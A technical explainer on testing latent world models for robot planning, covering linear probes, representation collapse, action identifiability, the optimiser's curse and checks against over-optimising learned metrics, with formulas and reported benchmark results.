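Labels such as "100 steps away" don't reliably measure difficulty either. Zhao and colleagues point out that recorded robots often take indirect routes, so an agent may be able to reach the goal in far fewer steps. In their tests on Cube, LeWorldModel succeeded on 51 percent of goals 50 steps ahead and 54 percent of goals 100 steps ahead.

Finally, the tester can compare the metric with the criterion on every executed plan. If a plan fails despite a low real-outcome cost, the metric is missing something the criterion requires, such as the angle of a block. If a plan succeeds despite a high cost, the metric is penalising a difference that is irrelevant to the task, often in the position of a hand. A few final images of each kind are usually enough to identify the detail responsible and decide whether to change the metric or the criterion.

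## Testing the representation: missing information and ignored information

If the metric ranks even real outcomes badly, a probe helps show whether the latents lack information the task depends on, or contain it but the metric doesn't use it. A probe is a small model trained to predict a physical quantity, such as a dot's position, from the latents of a frozen encoder.

### Fitting a probe

The tester needs images for which the quantity is known, which a simulator can supply. The simplest probe is linear. For latents $z_i$ and known values $s_i$, ridge regression finds the weights $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

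$$\sum_i \lVert W z_i + b - s_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is a small penalty on large weights. The usual score is $R^2$, computed on new images, with $\bar s$ as the average value:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W z_i + b - s_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \bar s - s_i \rVert^2}$$

The tester should also compare the error with the success criterion. On TwoRoom, Li and colleagues got an $R^2$ of 0.998 with a typical error of 1.8 pixels, well within the 16 pixels that count as success. On the same data, an $R^2$ of 0.9 would mean an error of about 13 pixels, which is close to the 16-pixel limit.

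The training and test images should come from different recordings, because neighbouring frames in a recording are nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues use separate episodes for fitting a probe, choosing its settings and scoring it. Li and colleagues first split 20,000 images at random, then refitted the probe without the 193 recordings that supplied the starts and goals of their 100 long-distance test tasks. The refitted probe's $R^2$ on those recordings was still at least 0.9975, so having training and test images from the same recordings had not inflated the first score.

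As a control, the tester gives the images of each recording the labels of another recording and fits the probe again. The $R^2$ on new images should then be zero or lower. A clearly higher value means that the training and test sets overlap, or that all the recordings follow a similar course, so that the time within a recording predicts the position. The $R^2$ on the training images is not useful here, because an unpenalised linear probe with 192 weights per quantity reaches about $192/n$ on $n$ randomly labelled training images, which is 0.64 for 300 images and 0.01 for 16,000.

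A linear probe comes first because it shows whether the quantity lies along fixed directions in the latent space. If it fails, a small neural network can test whether the information is there in another form. For example, *Sub-JEPA* (2026) trains a variant of LeWorldModel. A linear probe predicted the angle of the PushT block slightly worse from the variant's latents than from LeWorldModel's, but the gap closed with a nonlinear probe. For angles, the sine and cosine make better labels than degrees, because 179 and -179 degrees are almost the same orientation but far apart as numbers.

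Linear and nonlinear probes can both have correlations close to 1 and still differ greatly in error. For LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 and a mean squared error of 5.12 with a linear probe, compared with 0.9999 and 0.23 with a nonlinear one.

The planner scores predicted latents, so the probe has to work on those too. Applying the probe fitted on encoded latents to predicted ones shows whether the predictor keeps the quantity in the same directions. This matters because the metric compares predictions with an encoded goal. If the probe fails, a new one fitted on predicted latents shows whether they still contain the information in another form. Zhao and colleagues fitted new probes at every prediction step to compare two training methods. Training the predictor on its own multi-step rollouts lowered the probe error at every step for all four quantities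 they tested, although the result for the angle of the PushT block was uncertain.

| Encoded latents | Predicted latents | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fails | Probe fails | The encoder, after trying a larger probe and more data |
| Probe works | Probe fails | The predictor |
| Probe works | Probe works | The metric, if the ranking is still poor |

A high probe score shows only that the representation contains the information, not that the planner's distance reflects it. The probe learns its own weight for each direction in the representation, while the distance weights all directions equally.

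### Position in two of 192 directions

Li and colleagues' TwoRoom experiment shows that an agent can fail even when its representation contains the information it needs. They tested three trained LeWorldModels on 40 tasks, half of them with the goal in the other room, with a limit of 50 steps. A linear probe could read the dot's position almost perfectly, yet the agent reached only 1.7 percent of its goals. When the planner instead minimised the distance between the decoded positions, using the same predicted latents, success rose to 94.2 percent.

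The probe's weights can also be used to split the latent distance into a part that affects the position reading and a part that does not. Let $\delta = \hat z_H - z_g$ be the difference between the predicted latent and the goal latent. The probe's weight matrix $W$ has two rows of 192 weights, one for each position coordinate. Changing $\delta$ in a direction perpendicular to both rows leaves the reading unchanged, so the probe uses only the component of $\delta$ in the plane that the rows span.

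The point in this plane closest to $\delta$ has the form $W^\top c$, where $c$ minimises $\lVert \delta - W^\top c \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $WW^\top c = W\delta$. The position part of $\delta$ is therefore

$$P\delta = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W \delta$$

Multiplying the remainder by $W$ gives $W(\delta - P\delta) = 0$, so the remainder is at right angles to the plane. By Pythagoras' theorem,

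$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert P\delta \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta - P\delta \rVert^2$$

The position part supplied only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the squared distance. Suppose it is 0.1 for a plan that goes through the door and 0.4 for a plan that stops at the wall, and the rest of the squared distance is 40.0 for the first plan and 39.5 for the second. The totals are 40.1 and 39.9, so the planner picks the plan that stops at the wall.

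A small share is expected here, because LeWorldModel's Gaussian training term pushes the 192 latent directions towards contributing equally. If they did, any two would supply 1.04 percent, but position supplied less than that.

Li and colleagues then planned with each part alone and repeated the test with a probe trained without the recordings used for the test tasks. The percentages cover all three models.

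| Quantity the planner minimises | 40 tasks | 40 tasks, refitted probe | 100 long-distance tasks, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Position part only | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Remainder only | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

The encoder, predictor and search were the same in every row, so the metric accounts for the difference. A bigger search did not improve results with the original metric. One of the models still reached 2.5 percent with 1,000 candidates per iteration instead of 300, and 20 iterations instead of 10.

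Li and colleagues' candidate rankings also show that prediction errors were not the main reason for the near-zero correlation between LeWorldModel's cost and route length. Distance between decoded positions, computed from the same predictions, had a correlation of 0.860 with route length and placed the best candidate in the top 1 percent on average. The predictions contained enough information to rank the candidates well, but LeWorldModel's metric did not use it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes another TwoRoom model that already contained the information its planner needed.

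### A score learned from the time between states

Decoding the position requires labels, and someone has to know that position matters. Li and colleagues therefore trained a replacement metric from recordings alone. A small network, which they call a trajectory reachability model, takes the latents of two states and predicts how many steps apart they are in the recording. The planner minimizes the network's output, while the encoder and predictor stay frozen.

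On the 100 long-distance tasks, this method raised LeWorldModel's success from 7.0 to 96.7 percent. The training pairs excluded recordings that supplied a start or goal. The same method raised PLDM's success from 32.7 to 84.0 percent. When the same network was trained on shuffled time gaps as a control, success fell to 0 percent with both models, so the gain came from the learned relation between states and not from adding a network.

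The network needs examples that cover the distances and places the planner will encounter. On the 40 tasks, training on pairs from whole recordings gave 97.5 percent success, while training on the same number of pairs no more than 50 steps apart gave 36.7 percent. In a separate test, success was 100 percent when the recordings covered the doorway well and 0 percent when few of them did.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. Success on Reacher rose from 88.7 to 94.0 percent at best, and on Cube from 6.7 to 11.0 percent. For PushT goals 50 steps ahead, a related score trained on task states raised success from 40.0 to 52.7 percent when added to the usual distance. The score improved the ranking of candidates much more than it improved success, so other faults were limiting the agent.

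The learned score also shows a limit of the projection test, since removing a probe's directions does not necessarily remove the information. When Li and colleagues removed the position part and gave the network only the remainder, its ranking correlations were 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 with the full difference. The remainder therefore still held useful information about progress, in a form that neither the linear probe nor the latent distance could use.

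### When all latents become alike

Total collapse, in which every image gets nearly the same latent, makes prediction trivial. Partial collapse also lowers the loss, as when multiplying every latent by 0.1 divides the squared prediction error by 100 without changing the ranking of plans.

To detect collapse, a tester can encode a few thousand varied images and compare the distances between unrelated latents with the prediction error. It also helps to count how many directions the latents use. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the latents along their $i$-th principal direction, a common measure is

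$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This number equals 192 if the variance is the same in all 192 directions, and 2 if two directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Rescaling the latents does not change this number, so the tester needs both measurements.

A representation can pass these tests and still be poor. LeWorldModel's Gaussian term keeps the latents spread out, but that spread could reflect the lighting or the background.

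### Different states with similar latents

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of local collapse that can occur while the latents as a whole remain well spread, and gives a test for each.

- Appearance: take a state, a physically near reference and a far one, keeping only cases where the near reference has the closer latent. Then change the brightness, tint or texture of all three images. The test fails if the far reference becomes at least as close.
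- Different states: take one reference from the physically nearest quarter and one from the farthest. The test fails if the far one has the closer latent.
- Different actions: restore one simulator state and try seven actions from it. Find pairs of actions with very different results and pairs with similar results. If the encoded real outcomes reflect this difference, the test fails when the predicted outcomes do not.

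The table gives LeWorldModel's failure rates in percent, with each action held for 25 steps in the third test.

| Test | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 19.6 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Different states | 45.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.4 |
| Different actions | 14.5 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 6.6 |

Zeng and colleagues' tests compare distances between latents, so a representation can fail them either because information is missing or because differences in other directions outweigh it. On TwoRoom, the failure rate on the second test was 47.7 percent, about what random latents would give, even though Li and colleagues could read the position from LeWorldModel's latents with an $R^2$ of 0.998. A tester who sees a high failure rate should fit a probe before retraining the encoder.

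Zeng and colleagues also replayed three failed Cube episodes from restored simulator states. In two of the episodes, they executed an alternative plan that CEM had scored during its search but not used.

| | Plan that failed | Alternative that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First episode: real-outcome cost | 207.37 | 345.24 |
| Second episode: real-outcome cost | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Second episode: predicted cost | 2.87 | 55.00 |

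In the first episode, the failed plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal and the alternative left it 1.49 cm away. The metric ranked the failed plan higher even with real images, so a perfect predictor would not have helped. A misplaced arm does not explain this, because the alternative also ended closer to the goal in a measure that included the arm. In the second episode, the metric ranked the real outcomes correctly but ranked the predicted outcomes in the reverse order.

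In the third episode, the agent failed after Zeng and colleagues altered the appearance of its images. Restoring the original appearance for only the first plan made the episode succeed.

The replays show at which stage the order went wrong, but not what inside the network caused the error. For example, we can't tell from the first replay whether information was missing or ignored. Zeng and colleagues also chose the three episodes as illustrations, so the episodes don't show how common each fault is.

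Training against all three kinds of collapse raised success on Cube from 69.7 to 81.7 percent, but lower failure rates on the tests did not always come with higher success. Removing one of the added losses lowered the failure rate for different states from 32.8 to 28.9 percent, but success also fell by about two points. On Reacher, the failure rates for appearance and different states dropped a lot while success stayed at about 82 percent.

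### Objects and velocities that the latents leave out

An encoder can also omit one object from its latents. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on images of two balls. One ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, and the agent must steer the other to a target. Across pairs of images, the distance between latents had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the distance the free ball had moved and -0.0008 with the distance the steered ball had moved. The agent succeeded in 1.1 percent of episodes when the goal was four steps ahead.

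Adding a small network during training to recover the balls' positions from the latents raised success to 92.4 percent. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues conclude that the original encoder had omitted the steered ball. That is plausible, but their test also compares distances, and the added training could have raised success by giving the ball more weight in a representation that already contained it. A probe on the original latents would show whether the ball was missing. Their other results call for caution because distance correlations were close to zero on Reacher and Cube, even though the improved agent succeeded in 89.6 and 70.0 percent of episodes.

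A simulator offers a more direct way to check whether an object is missing from the representation. The tester renders two images that differ only in the object's position and compares their latents. If the latents are identical, no probe or metric can recover the difference. If they differ slightly but consistently, the representation contains the object's position, but the position has little effect on the latents.

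A single image usually does not show velocity, so an encoder that sees one frame at a time cannot supply it, however well it is trained. The tester can fit a velocity probe to one latent, then another to two or three consecutive latents. If only the second probe works, the predictor needs several past frames as input. The metric may still miss velocity, because it compares one predicted latent with the latent of one goal image. An arm that swings through the target pose then gets the same score as an arm that stops there.

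*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that models trained on pixels recover velocity poorly. Supplying the velocity directly improved these models' predictions of future latents, but the predictions were still worse than those of models trained on the full physical state.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) adds a test that uses pairs of states with opposite velocities to check whether the direction of motion can be read from the latents. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an encoder with about 13 times as many parameters barely changed the velocity probe's score (0.298 instead of 0.302), but accuracy in telling the direction fell to 0.525, about chance. An average score can therefore stay almost the same even when the latents lose the one distinction a controller needs. The probe's score of about 0.30 was modest, yet CartPole had the largest planning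 gain in the paper.

### Reading actions from changes in the latents

Probes for position and velocity test whether the latents encode the state, but a planner also needs different actions to change the latents in different ways. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this action-identifiability and tests it with an inverse probe, a small network that estimates the action from two consecutive latents and their difference.

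The lowest squared error that any such probe could reach is

$$R^* = \mathbb E\big[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(A \mid \Xi)\big]$$

where $A$ is the action and $\Xi$ the pair of latents with their difference. This is the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the change. It need not be zero even for a perfect encoder. When the dot in TwoRoom is against the wall, for instance, pushing gently or hard into the wall has the same result.

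The second latent can come from a real image or from the predictor. If it comes from the predictor, a probe could read the action perfectly even if the predicted effects are wrong, because the predictor receives the action as an input and could copy it into a spare coordinate of its output.

Chen and colleagues guard against this by training one probe on real changes and another on predicted changes, then testing each on both, which gives four error measurements. If the probe trained on predicted changes does well on predicted changes but badly on real ones, the predictor encodes actions in a way that does not match the environment. If the probe trained on real changes does badly even on real changes, the encoder may have lost the effects of actions, or the actions may have had no distinct effects.

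Across TwoRoom, PushT and Cube, the error on real changes tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did. Chen and colleagues used these measures to pick the better of two models and were right for 98.8 percent of pairs whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points.

A probe can sometimes recover the action from the latents even when they don't track the object the action is meant to move. On Cube, the robot's own movement could reveal the action if the latents left out the cube, so testers should fit a separate probe for the object.

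The opposite problem arises when little of the image moves. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* found that an encoder can then discard the pusher and the objects and still meet its prediction objective. Planning worked again after the encoder was trained so that a network could recover the action from its latents. The paper recommends probing the latents for sensitivity to actions before planning, since this check takes little compute. For larger encoders, however, the same training improved the probe results but did not yet improve planning.

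### Probe accuracy as a guide to success

Models with almost the same probe scores can have very different success rates, as the PushT comparison between LeWorldModel and DA-LeWM showed. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) measured how planning success relates to the $R^2$ of a physical-state probe, and to the paper's own VIScore measure, over many more models. VIScore multiplies three numbers that reflect whether rollouts stay within the task's tolerance, whether different actions lead to distinguishable predictions, and how rarely a search inside the model finds plans with a lower predicted cost than an expert's.

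The table gives rank correlations with success over several tasks, except for the last row, which covers one maze. The first two rows leave out Cube.

| Checkpoints compared | Probe $R^2$ | VIScore |
|---|---|---|
| Used to develop VIScore | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| From new training runs | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| From four other training methods | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| On a new maze task | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that VIScore tracks success far better than probing accuracy does. The gap is widest across models trained with different methods, which is the comparison that matters when choosing a model. Among checkpoints of similar models, probing accuracy predicted success moderately well, perhaps partly because probing accuracy and planning both improve during training.

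Probe scores also transferred poorly between tasks. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve from score to success rate on some tasks and used it to predict success on another. For checkpoints from new training runs, predictions based on the probe were off by 27.6 percentage points on average, compared with 18.2 points for always guessing the median success rate of the other tasks and 7.0 points for predictions based on VIScore.

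Success on Cube depends on whether the gripper takes hold of the cube, which none of VIScore's three factors measures. Models could score well on VIScore and still fail, and its correlation with success in the development set was -0.29. The probe's correlation on Cube was -0.05.

Training a representation to do well on probes does not reliably improve planning either. In one control, Zeng and colleagues added only a loss for recovering the physical state from the latents with a small network. Success rose from 69.7 to 80.7 percent on Cube and from 83.2 to 96.3 percent on TwoRoom, but fell from 82.3 to 67.2 percent on Reacher.

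## Testing whether the metric survives optimisation

A metric can rank a fixed set of outcomes well and still fail when a planner searches for its minimum. The planner returns the plan with the lowest score out of thousands, and that score may be low because the plan is good or because the metric is wrong. The search also reaches states that were rare in the training data, where the metric tends to be less accurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

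### The optimiser's curse

Suppose $N$ candidates are equally good, and each one's predicted cost is its true cost plus an independent Gaussian error $\epsilon_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The planner picks the lowest predicted cost, so its choice looks better than it is by $M = \max_i(-\epsilon_i)$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[M]} \le \mathbb E\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb E\big[e^{-t\epsilon_i}\big] = N e^{t^2 s^2/2}$$

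The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb E[M] \le (\ln N)/t + ts^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$, so

$$\mathbb E[M] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The limit is about $3.4s$ for 300 candidates and $4.3s$ for 9,000. The actual averages are about $2.9s$ and $3.8s$. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, because selection causes the disappointment.

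The optimiser's curse is weaker when the candidates' true values are further apart. For three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaces faulty simulation results in their original paper. Late in a CEM search, the candidates are nearly alike, so the curse is close to its strongest.

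If all candidates are equally good, the planner loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. It can lose when they differ. Let $a$ be the chosen plan and $b$ the truly best one. Since $a$ has the lower predicted cost,

$$c_{\text{true}}(a) - c_{\text{true}}(b) \le \epsilon(b) - \epsilon(a)$$

*SAFER* (2026), which presents a planner for self-driving cars, uses this to show that the loss depends on the errors for only two plans. If the errors are unbiased, $\epsilon(b)$ averages zero, so the average loss is at most the average optimism about the chosen plan.

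Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average. If the true costs have variance $v$ across candidates and both costs and errors are Gaussian, only a fraction $v/(v+s^2)$ of a candidate's apparent advantage is real. Shrinking all scores by the same fraction corrects the expected cost but doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because the order stays the same. The correction can change the choice only if some candidates, such as plans far from the training data, have less reliable scores than others.

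Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also conclude from the same formula that, with this kind of noise alone, a better score still means a better outcome on average, although the improvement is smaller than it looks. If more optimisation makes outcomes worse, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on where the search goes.

### Correlated errors and searches that adapt

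The bound $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ does not require independent errors, but correlation can make the actual optimism much smaller. If every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho \ge 0$, each error is the sum of a part shared by all candidates and a separate part with standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Only the separate part affects which candidate is selected, so the expected optimism is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors, or half that value when $\rho = 0.75$.

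Errors that are not Gaussian can do more damage. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a limit that uses only the standard deviation $s$ of the errors across the candidates. Suppose a planner picks candidate $i$ with probability $w_i/N$, so $w_i = 1$ for every candidate means no search. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the apparent gain over a random candidate differs from the true gain by at most

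$$s\,m, \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

Choosing the single best of 300 candidates gives $m = \sqrt{299} \approx 17.3$, five times the Gaussian limit. This worst case occurs when almost all the error belongs to one candidate, which is easy to miss when the average error is low. Choosing at random among the best 30 gives $m = 3$.

The Gaussian limits above do not cover CEM, which chooses new candidates where the predicted cost was low. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures search effort by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $K$ between the final and initial distributions, instead of counting candidates. Applied to Gaussian errors, its argument limits the average optimism to $s\sqrt{2K}$.

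If CEM reduces the standard deviation of each of 50 action numbers from 1 to 0.1 without moving the mean, $K$ is about 90 and the limit is $13.4s$. Calculating the limit from the count of 9,000 candidates would have given $4.3s$. The actual optimism is probably well below $13.4s$, because neighbouring plans share much of their error.

### Low test error and high regret

A learned metric or reward can have a low error on held-out data and still lead an optimiser to a very bad policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that separates the two causes. Let $D$ be the distribution of the training data, $D_\pi$ the distribution of outcomes under the optimised policy and $w$ the ratio of their densities. For an error $e$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

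$$\mathbb E_{D_\pi}|e| = \mathbb E_D\big[w|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_D[e^2]}$$

The first factor measures coverage and grows as the policy moves to outcomes that are rare in the data. A held-out test estimates the second factor.

Suppose a metric is exact except on one outcome in 10,000, whose cost it underestimates by 10. Its root-mean-square error is only $\sqrt{0.0001 \times 100} = 0.1$. If an optimiser always reaches this outcome, the metric's error is 10. The coverage factor is 100, so the bound is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$, which equals the error.

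The bound assumes that the policy never reaches an outcome with zero probability in the data. Without this assumption, even a test error of zero gives no guarantee. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes the related point that the error of a bounded reward cannot exceed a fixed size, but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. Low regret also requires good coverage of the best policy, because an optimiser may reject that policy if it scores too poorly.

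*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, on large policy sets, a model essentially cannot avoid ranking some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it gives all policies the same value or orders them exactly as the real environment does. The result assumes finitely many states and actions. It shows only that a reversed pair exists, and the reversal may be tiny or one that no practical planner would find. A tester therefore has to measure how much harm the planner's own search does.

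### The gap between predicted and true cost

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing average prediction error with the gap between predicted and true cost. By the same argument as for the decision-relevant residual, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the lowest true cost among the candidates by at most twice the largest gap for any candidate.

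In the paper's abstract, the relevant gap between predicted and true cost is the one for the plan the agent commits to, but the proof uses the largest gap among all candidates. Suppose plan A has a predicted and true cost of 5, while plan B has a predicted cost of 6 and a true cost of 1. The planner chooses A, where the gap is zero, even though B's true cost is 4 lower. Measuring the gap for the chosen plan detects overrated choices, but finding good plans that the planner rejected requires a known solution or a wider sample of executed candidates.

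You et al. define true cost as a distance between latents, so a small gap does not show that the metric is right. The comparison also has to include physical error.

In one set of experiments, three models trained the same way on PushT had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates from 78 to 92 percent. Across all TwoRoom and PushT runs, validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success. A measure of how well predicted rollouts matched real ones on states the planner can reach had a correlation of 0.62. Each combination of training method and task had only three seeds, and choosing models by the rollout measure did not work better than choosing them by success.

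### Over-optimisation curves from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. They worked with language models, where a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they used a large "gold" reward model to supply the preferences and serve as the independent measure. They trained smaller proxy models on these preferences, then optimised the proxies' scores. Higher scores are better in this work.

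One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original model is $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt K$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 responses. By 60,000 responses, about a third of the gain has gone, although the proxy score has kept rising.

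Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. The two methods used very different amounts of divergence to reach the same scores, so a safe limit on $K$ for one optimiser does not apply to another. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

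The 2026 work by Aouad and colleagues explains how the best gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, which has independent Gaussian rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln n_c,\; K)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. Search effort beyond $K \approx \ln n_c$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln n_c}$ by only about 40 percent.

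With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain. A curve proportional to $\ln n_c$ fitted almost as well, so the data support slow growth more clearly than the exact square-root form. A planner's errors may also be structured differently from a language model's, so the experiment has to be repeated with the planner.

### The pressure test

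The test raises the optimisation effort in steps while measuring the outcome independently.

1. Freeze the encoder, predictor and metric. Choose starts and goals that played no part in training or tuning them.
2. Fix a series of budgets, such as 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 candidates per iteration, and include a policy that does no search. For an agent with a trained policy, save checkpoints at regular intervals during training instead.
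3. Run every budget on the same tasks. Record the predicted cost, real-outcome cost and physical error of each executed plan, along with success.
4. Plot these measures against the budget and find where they part.
5. If the simulator allows it, repeat the test with a planner that predicts with the simulator and minimises the physical error directly.

Comparing the predicted cost, the real-outcome cost and the physical error helps to identify the failing part. If the predicted cost keeps falling but the real-outcome cost does not, the search is exploiting errors in the predictor, as in the larger searches on Metaworld. If the real-outcome cost also falls but the physical error rises, the search is exploiting flaws in the metric. If results get worse even when the planner minimises physical error with perfect predictions, the cause may be the planning horizon or the planner itself.

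If the gap between predicted and received return is the same at every budget, it is not evidence of exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured this gap for executed plans to test whether a gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did. Every planner's predicted return was too high by a similar amount, 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon. The value function's training favours high estimates, which explains why all the planners shared this offset.

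### Harder search with a learned score

Bakshi and Bose applied this kind of test to a score learned from preferences between recorded movements. They planned with the true simulator, so prediction errors could not cause a failure. Their MPPI planner created 256 plans by adding noise to the actions of a policy that imitated recorded behaviour, then took a weighted average of them. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly the average favours the highest-scoring plans. Lowering it makes the planner optimise the score more strongly without adding candidates.

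The table gives average true returns, where higher is better. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the last two tasks use a Metaworld arm.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
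| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned score did worse than no search in every row. The last column shows how much of the drop the learned score caused. On Hopper, searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and often missed a coming fall.

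Ordinary validation did not detect the failure. The scorer trained on 300 human labels predicted held-out comparisons with 97 percent accuracy, the highest of any scorer Bakshi and Bose trained, but with hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Experiments on the same labels suggested that the cause was 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered each of the 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, even in the correct order, it never opened. The planner needed the order of close alternatives, which the accuracy figure did not measure.

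The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was 88 percent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own proposals. Search is not always harmful, though, and on a window-opening task it raised the return from 295 to at least 375 at every number of labels tested.

### Acceptance checks to fix before optimising

The tester should write down the pass conditions before running the pressure test. Four checks cover the main ways a metric fails:

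- An independent measure improves on held-out tasks. It must not use the metric, the predictor or labels from the metric's training set.
- The metric agrees with that measure near the optimum. The sample should include the planner's own proposals and its lowest-cost candidates, because agreement can vanish during a search, as the rank tests at successive CEM stages showed.
- A deliberate search for good scores with bad outcomes finds few serious failures.
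- A stopping rule sets the largest budget the agent may use.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids bias in its evaluation by hiding the test outcomes from the optimiser. Choosing among metrics with the same test set brings back the winner's curse. Suppose ten metrics all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the tester runs each on 100 separate tasks. The standard error is 5 points, so on average the winner will look almost 8 points better than it is. The tester needs a fresh set of tasks to measure its true success rate.

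For the adversarial search, the tester can start from many different plans, minimise the predicted cost and execute the resulting plans in the simulator. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a small version of this search. It changes a recorded action by one gradient step towards a better score and keeps the cases where the model predicts the recorded future more closely from the altered action than from the original. It then restores the simulator and executes the altered action to check whether the physical outcome differs from the recording. Repeating the search with the cost computed from real outcomes instead of predicted ones shows whether the failures come from the metric.

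For PushT, the metric might have to meet three conditions. When the search is quadrupled, the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the change in success should be no worse than a 5-point drop. The 30 lowest-cost candidates should have a smaller average physical error than the other 270. At most 5 of 50 adversarial plans with predicted costs in the range of successful plans should fail. The right thresholds depend on how serious a failure would be.

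A simple stopping rule is to use the largest budget reached before the independent measure stops improving, then confirm the result on new tasks. The same rule can select a checkpoint for a trained policy. The predicted cost cannot serve as the stopping signal because it usually keeps falling while the outcome gets worse.

### A stopping rule from 100 comparisons

Bakshi and Bose derive a rule that estimates how much search a score can support. For a weighting of candidates at distance $m$ from no search, the guaranteed gain is the apparent gain minus $s\,m$. Searching harder raises both terms, and the rule stops the search where the guaranteed gain is largest. The weights fall linearly as the score falls, reaching zero for poor candidates.

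To estimate $s$, an independent judge picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. If the judge and the scorer agree on a share $c$ of the pairs, the estimated correlation is $\hat\rho = \sin(\pi(c - \tfrac12))$, assuming Gaussian scores. The rule sets $s$ to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 75 percent of pairs gives $\hat\rho \approx 0.71$, which allows some search, while agreement on 50 percent gives $\hat\rho = 0$, and the planner does not search.

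With the true return as the judge, this rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks, with average returns of 840 and 959. Hard search with the same scorers reached 611 and 351. But averaging the proposals without any search reached 852 and 1,051, so the rule prevented most of the harm from hard search but did not improve on skipping search. On the window task, where search helped, the rule was too cautious.

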